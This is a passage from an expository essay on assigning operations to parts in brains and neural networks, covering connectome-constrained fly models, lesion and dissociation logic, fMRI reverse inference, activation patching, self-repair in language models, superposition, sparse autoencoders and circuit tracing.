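Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of the task more directly in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the pattern of connections and the relative number of synapses from the connectome, and took the sign of each connection (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene activity. They didn't know how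 quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

To find these numbers, they trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best networks with 26 published studies of real neurons. Some neurons in the visual system respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting dimmer. The ten networks' typical prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference researchers had measured. The networks also correctly identified two groups of neurons, T4 and T5, that respond to motion in particular directions.

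Neither the wiring nor the task was enough on its own. Networks with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted neurons' brightness preferences well, but predicted their direction preferences poorly. Networks that were trained on the task, but were built using only which types of cell connect and not which individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

Even with both, the 50 networks did not all work the same way. T4c neurons, a subtype of T4, respond to upward motion in real flies. In the networks that reproduce this, a T4c neuron receives fast excitation from the center of its receptive field and slower inhibition from points above. When a bright edge moves up, the excitation arrives before the inhibition, and the neuron responds. When the edge moves down, it passes the upper points first, so the slower inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation.

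Other networks with the same wiring had T4c neurons that preferred downward motion or no direction. In the networks where T4c preferred downward motion, two of the neurons that inhibit it had swapped their preferences for brightening and dimming. These networks performed the task almost as well, with an average error of 5.316 against 5.297 for the correct group. The wiring and the task alone would therefore have given Lappalainen and colleagues little reason to choose between the two accounts of what these neurons do. When they kept only the networks in which T4c had the correct preference, the two inhibiting neurons also had the correct preferences.

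### How much do we need to record?

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, simulated a "teacher" network, which stands for a real nervous system, and trained a "student" network to imitate it. The student was given the teacher's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responds to input. The student often performed the teacher's task with different internal activity, so the connections alone left that activity ambiguous, but recording a few of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity.

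We can see why from a network with only four neurons. Neuron A sends a signal x to neurons B and C, which both pass their output to D. Suppose we know these connections, and know that D must produce 2x, but don't know how much B and C amplify their input. If B multiplies it by b and C by c, then

bx + cx = 2x, so b + c = 2

Both neurons might multiply by 1, or B might multiply by 2 while C does nothing. Both cases fit the wiring and the task. But if we record B and find that it multiplies by 0.5, we can work out that C multiplies by 1.5 without recording C.

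In larger networks, the number of neurons that researchers need to record depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the total number of neurons, so a large network with simple activity may need recordings from only a few. Without the connectome, student networks couldn't predict the activity of unrecorded neurons. The map is therefore useful, although this evidence comes from simulations in which the student's wiring was exactly right and no signals travelled outside it. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a fuller account of the work, explains that researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons are most worth recording.

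Lappalainen and colleagues found that the density of connections also matters. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's activity from its task and its connections, without knowing the connection strengths. When the networks had a tenth of the possible connections, the typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85. At four fifths, the correlation fell to 0.38, because there were more unknown strengths and more ways to do the task. When the researchers also had rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

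### Recording and mapping the same mouse

The MICrONS project avoided part of this problem by measuring activity and wiring in the same animal. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) present the data in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The researchers showed videos to a single mouse and recorded activity in a block of its visual cortex measuring 1.2 by 1.1 by 0.5 millimetres. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that they recorded about 76,000 neurons over 14 sessions. They then imaged the tissue with an electron microscope and reconstructed about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

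Here the researchers had recordings of each neuron's responses, so they did not have to guess them from its wiring. They trained an artificial network on the recordings to predict how each neuron would respond to new images. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how they then used the trained network to predict structural properties of the neurons, reasoning from activity to anatomy. This can show how responses are related to structure, but it doesn't identify the operation that a neuron contributes to seeing, for the same reason that a transistor's response to brightness didn't identify what the transistor does. The map is very detailed, but it covers only a small piece of one mouse's brain, and many of the neurons that influence this piece lie outside it.

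### What the wiring can and cannot settle

A wiring diagram is most useful for ruling things out. If no route connects two neurons, one can influence the other only through something that is not in the diagram, such as a drifting chemical. A diagram can also suggest hypotheses to test. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the fly's connections that six types of neuron probably detect the orientation of edges, and left this for experiments to test. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (June 2026), Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues traced the connections from touch-sensitive bristles on the fly's head to the circuits for grooming. They already knew that touching different bristles makes a fly clean different parts of its head, so they knew what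 the circuit had to achieve.

A wiring map alone doesn't show whether a brain is nearly decomposable. Some researchers have found short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's connectome, which suggests that activity could spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead used the connectome to model how activity changes over time. In this model, small groups of neurons behave almost independently, and stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. Both results can be true, since a path may exist but carry only a weak signal. To find out how far activity spreads, researchers would have to stimulate neurons in living flies, as Randi and colleagues did in worms.

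The review *Connectomes* describes a connectome-based simulation as a twin of the wiring rather than of the living brain. Modellers have to add whether each connection excites or inhibits, and an error in identifying a neuron's chemical messenger carries over into the simulation. They also have to assume how a connection's strength depends on its number of synapses, how individual neurons respond, and what state the animal is in. The review concludes that simple models like the one Shiu and colleagues built can predict only the behaviour of populations of neurons, not of single cells. This seems too pessimistic for some circuits in the fly. The model correctly predicted that a cell type with only one cell on each side of the brain would respond to one group of touch neurons and not the other. But Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's exact firing rates either.

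More measurements can fill these gaps. The microprocessor had no such gaps, but Jonas and Kording still needed an engineer's account of what processors do to make sense of their results. A trained neural network doesn't have them either, since researchers can read all of its weights.

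## How is an operation assigned to a part, and what if they do not line up?

Researchers find out what a part does by removing it, stimulating it or recording from it. Neuroscientists have done all three to area MT, the visual region that carries information about motion and depth. Recordings showed that each MT cell fires most when something moves in a particular direction. In 1988 William Newsome and Edmond Paré destroyed MT cells in monkeys trained to judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting while many of the dots moved at random. Afterwards the monkeys needed a much stronger motion signal to judge the direction, but they could still judge the orientation of faint, stationary stripes about as well as before. Two years later Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and Newsome passed a weak current through small groups of MT cells during the motion task. When they stimulated cells that fire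 most for upward motion, the monkeys more often judged that the dots were moving up.

Recording a part shows only what its activity correlates with, as some transistors' activity correlated with the brightness of a pixel. Removing the part can show that the rest of the system does worse without it. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the advantage of studying brain damage over scanning healthy people, since it can identify regions that are necessary for a task, not just involved in it. But a lesion may also cut nerve fibres that only pass through the damaged area. And, as Bechtel and Richardson warned, even a lesion that spares such fibres doesn't directly reveal what the missing region did.

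Stimulation can show that activity in a part is enough to change the behaviour while everything else is working. But it sometimes acts more like a brief lesion than like normal activity. For example, magnetic or electrical stimulation of some brain areas makes people worse at telling their fingers apart and at handling numbers.

The MT experiments are convincing because their results fit together. On their own, the lesion results could mean that MT only helps the monkeys pay attention to moving things. But the recordings suggested that certain cells in MT signal upward motion, and stimulating those cells produced the error we would expect if they do.

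### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation occurs when damage impairs one task and spares another. Newsome and Paré's result is an example, since the damage affected motion and not stripes. On its own, a dissociation may show only that one task is harder. Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource, of which a healthy brain has 100 units. The first task needs 80 units and the second 50. If damage leaves 60 units, the brain can no longer do the first task but can still do the second, although no part is dedicated to either.

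In a double dissociation, one case of damage impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A. A single resource can't produce this pattern, because if A needs more of it than B, anyone with enough for A also has enough for B. The textbook example comes from memory. After surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobes in 1953, Henry Molaison could repeat a string of digits normally but could hardly form new lasting memories. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice later described K.F., who could repeat only one or two digits but learned lists of words at a normal rate. Whatever holds digits for a few seconds must therefore differ in some way from whatever forms lasting memories.

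Two tasks can doubly dissociate even if neither has a part of its own. A binary adder that loses the carry from its lowest column gets 5 + 1 wrong and 5 + 2 right. If the carry works but the lowest digit of the answer is stuck at 0, the adder gives 6 for both sums, so it gets 5 + 1 right and 5 + 2 wrong. The two faults doubly dissociate the sums, but the adder has no separate parts for 5 + 1 and 5 + 2. The faults show only that at least two things inside the adder can fail separately and that the sums depend on them differently. Identifying those two things requires an account of how addition works.

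Researchers can also miss a dissociation if they test too few people or use insensitive tests. In 2025 Griffis and Boes objected to a study of visual deficits in a large group of stroke patients, arguing that a lack of statistical significance is not evidence against modularity. The researchers who ran the study replied in the journal *Brain*.

### When either of two parts is enough

A more basic problem arises when a system has a spare. Suppose it produces its output if either part A or part B works:

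| Working parts | Output |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| B only | Yes |
| A only | Yes |
| Neither | No |

When either of two parts can perform an operation alone, removing one at a time changes nothing. Someone who tests the parts this way will score both as irrelevant, even though they are the only parts that matter. They would also conclude that a healthy person needs neither kidney to clean the blood, because either one can do it without the other.

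If the output requires both A and B, removing one part at a time overstates their combined contribution. Removing either part eliminates the whole output, so each part's score equals the whole output, and the two scores add up to twice the actual output.

Removing parts in combination reveals the difference, but the number of combinations grows very fast. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and more than 10⁴³ possible groups. One could instead give each part the average difference it makes over every order in which the parts could be added, a measure known in game theory as the Shapley value. A and B would then score a half each, which is better than zero. But they would also score a half each if both were necessary, so the average hides how they are organised. (Some methods of splitting a network's weights build ablation in combination into the training objective.)

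It is cheaper to run the experiment in both directions, removing A from the intact system and also restoring A to a system that lacks both parts:

| Organisation | Remove A from the intact system | Restore A when both are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | No change | Output returns |
| Both parts are needed | Output lost | No change |

In a living brain, restoring a part is rarely possible. In a neural network it is easy.

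### Reasoning from activity to operations

Much of the evidence about healthy human brains comes from recordings, especially fMRI. Researchers usually choose a task that they think involves some mental process and look for regions that become active while people do it. Sometimes they reason in the other direction, inferring the mental process from the active region. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this *reverse inference*. For example, researchers scanned mother rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when pups were suckling than when the mothers received cocaine. They concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine. This inference would be valid if the striatum were active only during reward. Otherwise, activity there is evidence of reward, but its strength depends on what else activates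 the region.

Poldrack expressed this with Bayes' theorem. Let L mean that a task engages language and A mean that a region is active. Then

P(L | A) = P(A | L) P(L) / [P(A | L) P(L) + P(A | not L) P(not L)]

where P(L | A) is the probability that language is engaged given that the region is active, and P(L) is the probability we would have assigned before looking at the scan. To get numbers, Poldrack took a 20-millimetre cube in Broca's area, the region of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language, and searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons:

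| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

If we start out undecided, with P(L) = 0.5, activity in the region raises the probability of language to

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

Activity multiplies the odds that the task involves language by about 2.3, which is called the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. A starting probability of 0.2 would rise to 0.36, and one of 0.8 would rise to 0.90. So the scan adds little for someone who already has good reason to think the task involves language, and it shouldn't be enough to convince someone who doubts it.

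The factor also depended on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube at the same spot and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. The region researchers usually call Broca's area is about as large as a 28-millimetre cube. Poldrack also thought the database's categories were too coarse. "Language" covers recognising letters, retrieving meanings and planning speech, and a region might be quite selective for one of these.

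Henson (2006) proposed another way to use scans, which he called forward inference. Suppose one theory holds that two tasks involve the same processes and another holds that they don't. If the tasks produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, that supports the second theory. The researcher doesn't need to know what any region does, so forward inference can help to choose between lists of operations but can't by itself assign an operation to a part.

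### One region, many tasks

Like Broca's area, the typical brain region is active in many kinds of task. Anderson and Pessoa (2011), in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, divided the brain into 78 regions and recorded which were active in 1,138 experiments from 11 domains, such as vision, reasoning and emotion. They scored each region from 0, if all its activity came from one domain, to 1, if it came equally from all 11. The average score was 0.70, and the average region was active in 95 tasks spread over nine domains. When they used much smaller regions, the average score fell to 0.52, but of the 595 small regions with enough data, only two were active in just one domain.

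Anderson and Pessoa conclude that activity in a region usually gives only weak to moderate evidence about which kind of task someone is doing. They understate the evidence for some regions because they divide probabilities, whereas Poldrack divides odds. For the left amygdala, they report a factor of 6.64, which means that activity there raises the probability of the most likely domain, presumably emotion, from a starting value of 1 in 11 (0.09) to 0.60. The odds rise by a factor of about 15, which is strong evidence by the usual convention. Regions differ a good deal, and for the left superior frontal cortex, which took part in almost everything, the factor is below 2 on either measure.

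*Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) attributes the pattern to evolution and development, which often put existing circuits to new uses, while the circuits frequently keep their old ones. If so, tasks in different domains should share many regions but connect them differently. *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2013) describes a test of this with ten domains. The test counts two regions as partners in a domain if they are active together more often than their separate rates of activity would predict. To compare two domains, it divides twice the number of shared items by the sum of the two domains' item counts, so two domains with ten regions each, six of them shared, would score 12/20 = 0.6.

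| | Brain networks | Random networks of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Shared regions | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Shared partnerships | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The figures fit reuse better than they fit two alternatives. If the brain were made of separate modules, different tasks would share few regions. If every task engaged the whole brain in the same way, tasks would share both regions and the connections between them. However, the differences from chance are modest, and activity in the same experiments doesn't show that two regions work together.

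Studies of brain damage also find that tests and regions rarely match one to one. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (2026) relates patients' test scores to damaged cortex and severed connections. The results depended partly on how strong a correlation had to be to count as a link. When the researchers counted any correlation of at least 0.175, most tests were linked to several damaged areas, and those areas were linked to several tests. A correlation of 0.175 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores. When they required stronger correlations, the patterns became more varied, and more tests had no link to any damage.

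### Changing the operations or the parts

If an operation and a part don't match, either may be badly described. Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 for redescribing the operations. Their example is an area on the underside of the left temporal lobe that is active when people read, but also in many tasks without words. Calling it a reading area leaves most of its activity unexplained. All the tasks seem to require combining perceptual and motor information, so Price and Friston proposed "sensorimotor integration" as the area's single operation. If every region had a suitable label, researchers could predict the operation from the active region, and vice versa. Price and Friston called such a list of labels a *cognitive ontology*.

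Klein, in *Cognitive ontology and region- versus network-oriented analyses* (2012), replies that we are unlikely to learn anything interesting about cognition from labels this abstract. "Sensorimotor integration" does look too broad. Nearly every task in a scanner requires someone to see or hear something and press a button, so it is hard to think of a task in which the area should be inactive if the label is right.

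Anderson and Penner-Wilger's own example is more promising. They looked at a small area of the left precentral gyrus that is involved both in sensing one's fingers and in representing numbers, and found 80 tasks in the literature that activated it. Besides fingers and numbers, these included holding back a response, producing items from a category, and remembering or judging order. They asked what all of these tasks could use, and one of their suggestions was a store that keeps items in order. This suggestion is specific enough to test. If it is right, a task that needs no ordered storage should not depend on the area, and disrupting the area should impair memory for the order of items more than memory for the items themselves.

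The other possibility is to redraw the parts. In 2012 Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher located language areas separately in each person they scanned instead of averaging over people. They found that Broca's area contains patches that respond to language and not to other tasks, next to patches that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The patches lie in slightly different places in different people, so a database that pools everyone's coordinates blurs them together. This may explain much of Poldrack's weak result, and it fits his finding that smaller cubes were more selective.

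Researchers can also assign an operation to a network of regions. Anderson and Pessoa allow that networks may be specific to a domain even if the regions in them are not. Weiskopf argues that if two overlapping regions perform different operations, we can't always change one operation without changing the other, and so may doubt that they are distinct. A commentary on his *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* answers that he would have to show that whole networks overlap, since two networks can share a region and still differ. The answer is sound, but it makes it harder to test whether the operations are distinct, because disabling one network while sparing another that shares most of its regions would require interfering with particular connections, not just damaging a region.

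Another option, which Burnston defended in 2016 and again in his later work on contextualism, is to keep the region and let its operation vary with context. Joseph McCaffrey suggested in 2015 that no one of these policies is right for the whole brain. He compares brain areas to genes and organs, which have several functions for different reasons. Some areas may perform one operation that many tasks need, and others may do different things in different settings. This seems right, and it makes the choice an empirical question about each area. If a single description, fixed in advance, predicts which new tasks will need the area, redescription has worked. If predictions succeed only within certain contexts, Burnston's approach is better. If damage to one half of the area has a different effect from damage to the other half, the area is two parts.

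### Does every task involve the whole brain?

Nearly two centuries ago, Franz Joseph Gall divided the cortex into organs for 27 mental faculties, including wit and love of offspring. His opponent Marie Jean Pierre Flourens thought every area contributed to every kind of function. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (2025) suggests that the methods available since then have favoured Gall's view, beginning with the discovery that damage to particular areas disrupts language.

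Westlin, Theriault and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions*, think that these methods still mislead. They argue that researchers look for small active areas and then use statistics that find nothing else. In one experiment, people had to tell letters from numbers. After 25 trials, about 20 per cent of the brain showed a significant increase in signal, mostly in the visual cortex. After 500 trials, the figure was about 72 per cent, and a more flexible model of how blood flow responds raised it to about 96 per cent.

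This shows that a small active area in a scan may be only the strongest part of a much wider response, but not that 96 per cent of the brain helps to tell letters from numbers. Some of the activity may accompany the task without contributing to it, as the rhythms in the microprocessor did. Westlin and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply, correctly, that lesions and other interventions have weaknesses too, but recording more trials won't remedy those weaknesses.

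Some of their other evidence does come from interventions. When people wear a blindfold for a long time, their visual cortex starts to respond to touch. Disrupting it with magnetic pulses then makes them worse at telling Braille characters apart, but the same pulses don't have this effect on people who haven't been blindfolded. The experiment is good evidence that an area's contribution can change with circumstances. It is also a successful localization, since disrupting a particular area had a particular effect.

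Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024), in *The tip of the iceberg*, add that different systems in the brain can support the same ability, as when people recover language after damage to the areas that used to support it. Biologists call this *degeneracy*. It causes the same problem as parts A and B above, because a lesion that has no lasting effect doesn't prove that the damaged area did nothing. But degeneracy is compatible with localization, because in the system with a spare, the operation has two locations and an experimenter can find both.

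Noble and colleagues don't go as far as Flourens. They reject the view that brain areas are interchangeable and expect specialised circuits for basic sensory processing and for urgent reactions, such as fleeing from a bee. They also say that studying an area in relative isolation can sometimes be informative. They disagree with more traditional researchers mostly about complex abilities such as language.

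The opposing case is strong for language. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews evidence that a set of frontal and temporal areas in the left hemisphere responds selectively to language, whether people are listening, reading or speaking, and that damage to these areas impairs language. If this is right, at least one complex ability has its own network. But language is a whole capacity, not an operation. We can't infer from a dedicated network which area retrieves a word's meaning or works out who did what to whom, or whether the areas divide the work that way.

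### Activation patching

Researchers who study neural networks can also start from either the parts or the operations, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). In both cases, they commonly test the match by *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of the network into another.

Take the text in which "Ada Brindlewick" appears once and which breaks off after a later "Ada". The researcher makes a second version in which the first "Ada" is "Tom", so that the model has no reason to continue the final "Ada" with "Brindlewick". The experiment then goes as follows:

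1. Run the original text, save every activation, and note the probability of "Brindlewick". Suppose it is 0.8.
2. Run the altered text. Suppose the probability is 0.1.
3. Run the altered text again, but when the computation reaches a chosen head at a chosen position, replace that head's output with the one saved in step 1. Let the network compute everything after that as usual.
4. Express the new probability as a share of the difference between the first two runs. If it is 0.45, the patch has restored (0.45 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 50 per cent of the effect.
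5. Repeat for other heads and positions.

Suppose one head has a large effect at the position of "Brindlewick". In the altered text, the word before "Brindlewick" is "Tom", and the patch restores what the head computed when that word was "Ada". We would expect this effect if the head copies the previous word. Because the two texts differ by only one word, we learn more about the operation than we would from ablation, which might also disrupt grammar or anything else the head does.

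Researchers can also patch from the altered run into the original one. As with parts A and B, restoring finds components that are sufficient on their own but tends to miss those that work only together, while corrupting misses any component that has a backup. A head that scores zero in one direction may score highly in the other, so researchers who report only one direction can draw the wrong conclusion about how the heads are organised.

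Patching has also revealed reuse in language models. In 2024 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared the heads that GPT-2 medium uses to complete a sentence with the right person's name and to pick an object's colour from a list. About 78 per cent of the heads were the same. The tasks look different, but both require the model to rule out some candidates and copy a remaining one from earlier in the text. The model was poor at the colour task, apparently because a few heads that rule out candidates in the name task were not doing so in the colour task. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they did in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. A redescribed operation needs this kind of evidence, in which a description learned from one task leads to a successful intervention in another.

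### Locating a fact and editing it

The best-known use of patching is a study of how a language model recalls facts, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Kevin Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, sentences such as one about the Space Needle that stops just before the name of the city. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". Then they restored one activation at a time from the run without noise, a procedure they called causal tracing. Averaged over about 1,000 facts, restoring activations in the middle layers at the last word of the subject had an especially large effect on the prediction. Most of this effect came from the neurons and little from the attention heads. Meng and colleagues inferred that the neurons in these layers retrieve facts about a subject. They then changed the weights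 of a single middle layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and took the success of such edits as evidence for their inference.

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by editing the same facts in different layers of another model, GPT-J. They found almost no relation between the strength of the tracing effect in a layer and the success of edits there, and many edits succeeded in layers where tracing had found little effect. Some layers were better to edit than others, but the tracing results for a given fact were not useful for choosing among them.

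The reason may be that tracing and editing test different things. Each layer adds something to a vector that later layers read. Tracing identifies the places where restoring that vector is enough to bring the answer back. An edit only has to add something to the vector, at some layer, that makes later layers produce a different answer, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the original answer. The result of Hase and colleagues therefore removes the support for causal tracing that Meng and colleagues drew from successful edits, but it doesn't refute causal tracing.

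### Networks that compensate for damage

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that language models also have something like the spare part B. They disabled the attention heads of one layer at a time in a model with seven billion weights. Each layer adds to a running total, so they could compare how much a layer contributes directly to the score of the model's answer with how much the score falls without it. Suppose the score is 10 and the layer contributes 4. If nothing else changes, removing the layer should leave 6. If removing it leaves 9 instead, later layers must have made up 3.

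McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation repeatedly. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The model had not been trained with components randomly switched off, a method engineers sometimes use to make a network robust, so that method does not explain the result.

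In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda disabled single heads and found that compensation was common but incomplete, and varied a lot from one text to another. Some of it involved no spare component. A transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size before making its prediction, and this step alone could restore as much as 30 per cent of a disabled head's direct contribution.

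Suppose a head contributes 3 units in the direction of the answer, the rest of the network contributes another 3, and the vector also has 8 units in unrelated directions. The vector's length is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves 6/10 = 0.6 in the answer direction. Removing the head shortens the vector to √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.54, so rescaling now leaves 3/8.54 ≈ 0.35. Dividing by the original length would have left 3/10 = 0.3, so the change in rescaling makes up a sixth of the loss, although no other component has responded to the head's removal.

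The kind of compensation that follows an ablation determines how many parts the operation should be assigned to. If another head takes over, the operation has two locations, but if the loss shrinks because of rescaling, it has only one, and the ablation result understates that part's contribution. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by holding the scale at its original value and checking whether later components still change.

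To test which localization methods can be trusted, Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *MIB*. It scores methods for picking out the components a model needs for a task by keeping the chosen components, ablating the rest together, and measuring how well the model still performs. This avoids the mistake of judging each part by removing it alone. The most successful methods either estimated the effects of many patches at once from the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, or searched directly for a set of components that could do the task. A high score shows that the chosen components are enough for the task, but not what each one does.

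Sharkey and colleagues think many difficulties of this kind come from the choice of parts. They cite evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that some representations span several layers. They also read the results of intervening on whole layers as a sign that a layer is too coarse a unit. If a hypothesis about a component fails, they say, one must either improve the hypothesis or divide the network differently.

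## Are a neural network's built-in units its working parts?

A network's layers, attention heads and neurons may not be its working parts, even though they look like obvious ones. Its designers chose these units before training, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping to one operation per unit, so it isn't surprising that many neurons and heads respond to unrelated kinds of input. Better recordings might help a neuroscientist puzzled by a brain region, but a neural network's activity can already be recorded perfectly. If its units are still puzzling, the problem must be the choice of units, or the assumption that suitable units exist.

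### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose a network has two neurons, whose activations may here be positive or negative, and has to represent three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it mentions money, and whether it asks a question. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

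- French: (1, 0)
- money: (−0.5, 0.87)
- question: (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is present, the network adds its direction to the activations. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. For a French text with neither of the other features, the check for French gives 1, and the checks for money and question each give −0.5. This unwanted −0.5 is interference. If the later layer treats negative results as zero, it does no harm, but it does when several features are present together:

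| Features present | Activations | Check for French | Check for money | Check for question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Money | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and money | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature appears in one text in a hundred, independently of the others, about 1 per cent of the texts with any of these features have more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, 57 per cent do.

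The first neuron responds to all three features. Silencing it removes "French" completely and lowers the checks for money and for a question from 1 to 0.75 each. Someone who ablated this neuron would find that it affects everything, and might never guess that the network represents three features. Older statistical methods that look for independent directions wouldn't find all three either, because two neurons allow only two independent directions.

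Sharkey and colleagues think it is still unclear whether networks literally use superposition or whether it is only a useful way to think about them. Researchers usually combine superposition with the assumption that each feature is a single direction, which seems false for some features. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2's representations of the days of the week form a circle.

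### Learning new units from the activations

If features overlap, researchers need a method that can find more directions than there are neurons. The most popular method has been the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that they train on the activations of the network they are studying. It turns each vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then turns the list back into a vector. Researchers call the entries in the list latents and the full set a dictionary.

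Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the two steps with equations that amount to

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

where x is the vector of activations and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder, which consists of E and b, works out how active each latent is. The decoder gives each latent a fixed direction, which is a column of D, multiplies it by the latent's activity, and adds up the results with a constant vector c. In the simplest version, training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

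‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstructed one. The second term penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The two-neuron example shows what the penalty does. The three directions add up to zero, so the vector (1, 0) can be reconstructed exactly either as one unit of "French" or as two units of "French" plus one each of "money" and "question". The activities add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which has only one active latent. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and instead keeps only the k most active latents for each input.

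To find out what a latent represents, researchers look for what the texts that activate it most have in common, or ask a language model to do so. Sharkey and colleagues mention one latent that did better than the official labels on a standard test of whether sentences are grammatical, but they say that more often no small set of latents captures the concept a researcher is interested in.

A sparse autoencoder lists what a layer's activations represent, but it doesn't show how the layer produced them. A *transcoder* has the same form, but it learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input. Suppose a layer receives a vector that represents Dallas and adds one that represents Texas. An autoencoder trained on the output might have a latent for Texas, while a transcoder might have a latent that responds to the Dallas vector by adding the Texas vector, which makes it a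 candidate for an operation. A transcoder's latents work much like neurons, but there are many more of them, and few are active at once.

### Putting the units back together

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for combining these units into an account of how a model produces a single response. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a "cross-layer" transcoder, whose latents take their input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million latents.

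They then replaced the model's neurons with the latents and left the attention heads unchanged. For an 18-layer research model, the best of these replacement models predicted the same next word as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only texts where the original predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence.

A model that agrees half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt. They add error terms that make up for whatever the latents got wrong, and they fix the attention shares and the rescaling of vectors at their values in the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. The corrections guarantee this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the latents are the right units. Useless latents would agree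 just as well, with larger error terms.

Once the attention shares and the rescaling are fixed, the direct influence of one latent on another is its activity multiplied by a weight. Suppose "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 on "say Austin", while "say a capital" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 1 and 1.2, so together they give "say Austin" an input of 2.2. An *attribution graph* shows all these contributions as arrows that lead from the words of the prompt, through the latents, to the predicted word.

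The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine tenths of its points, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the researchers group latents with similar roles by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model completed it with "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

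They found evidence of both. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to say a capital. These two routes meet at latents that make it more likely to say "Austin". A more direct route also links Dallas to Austin.

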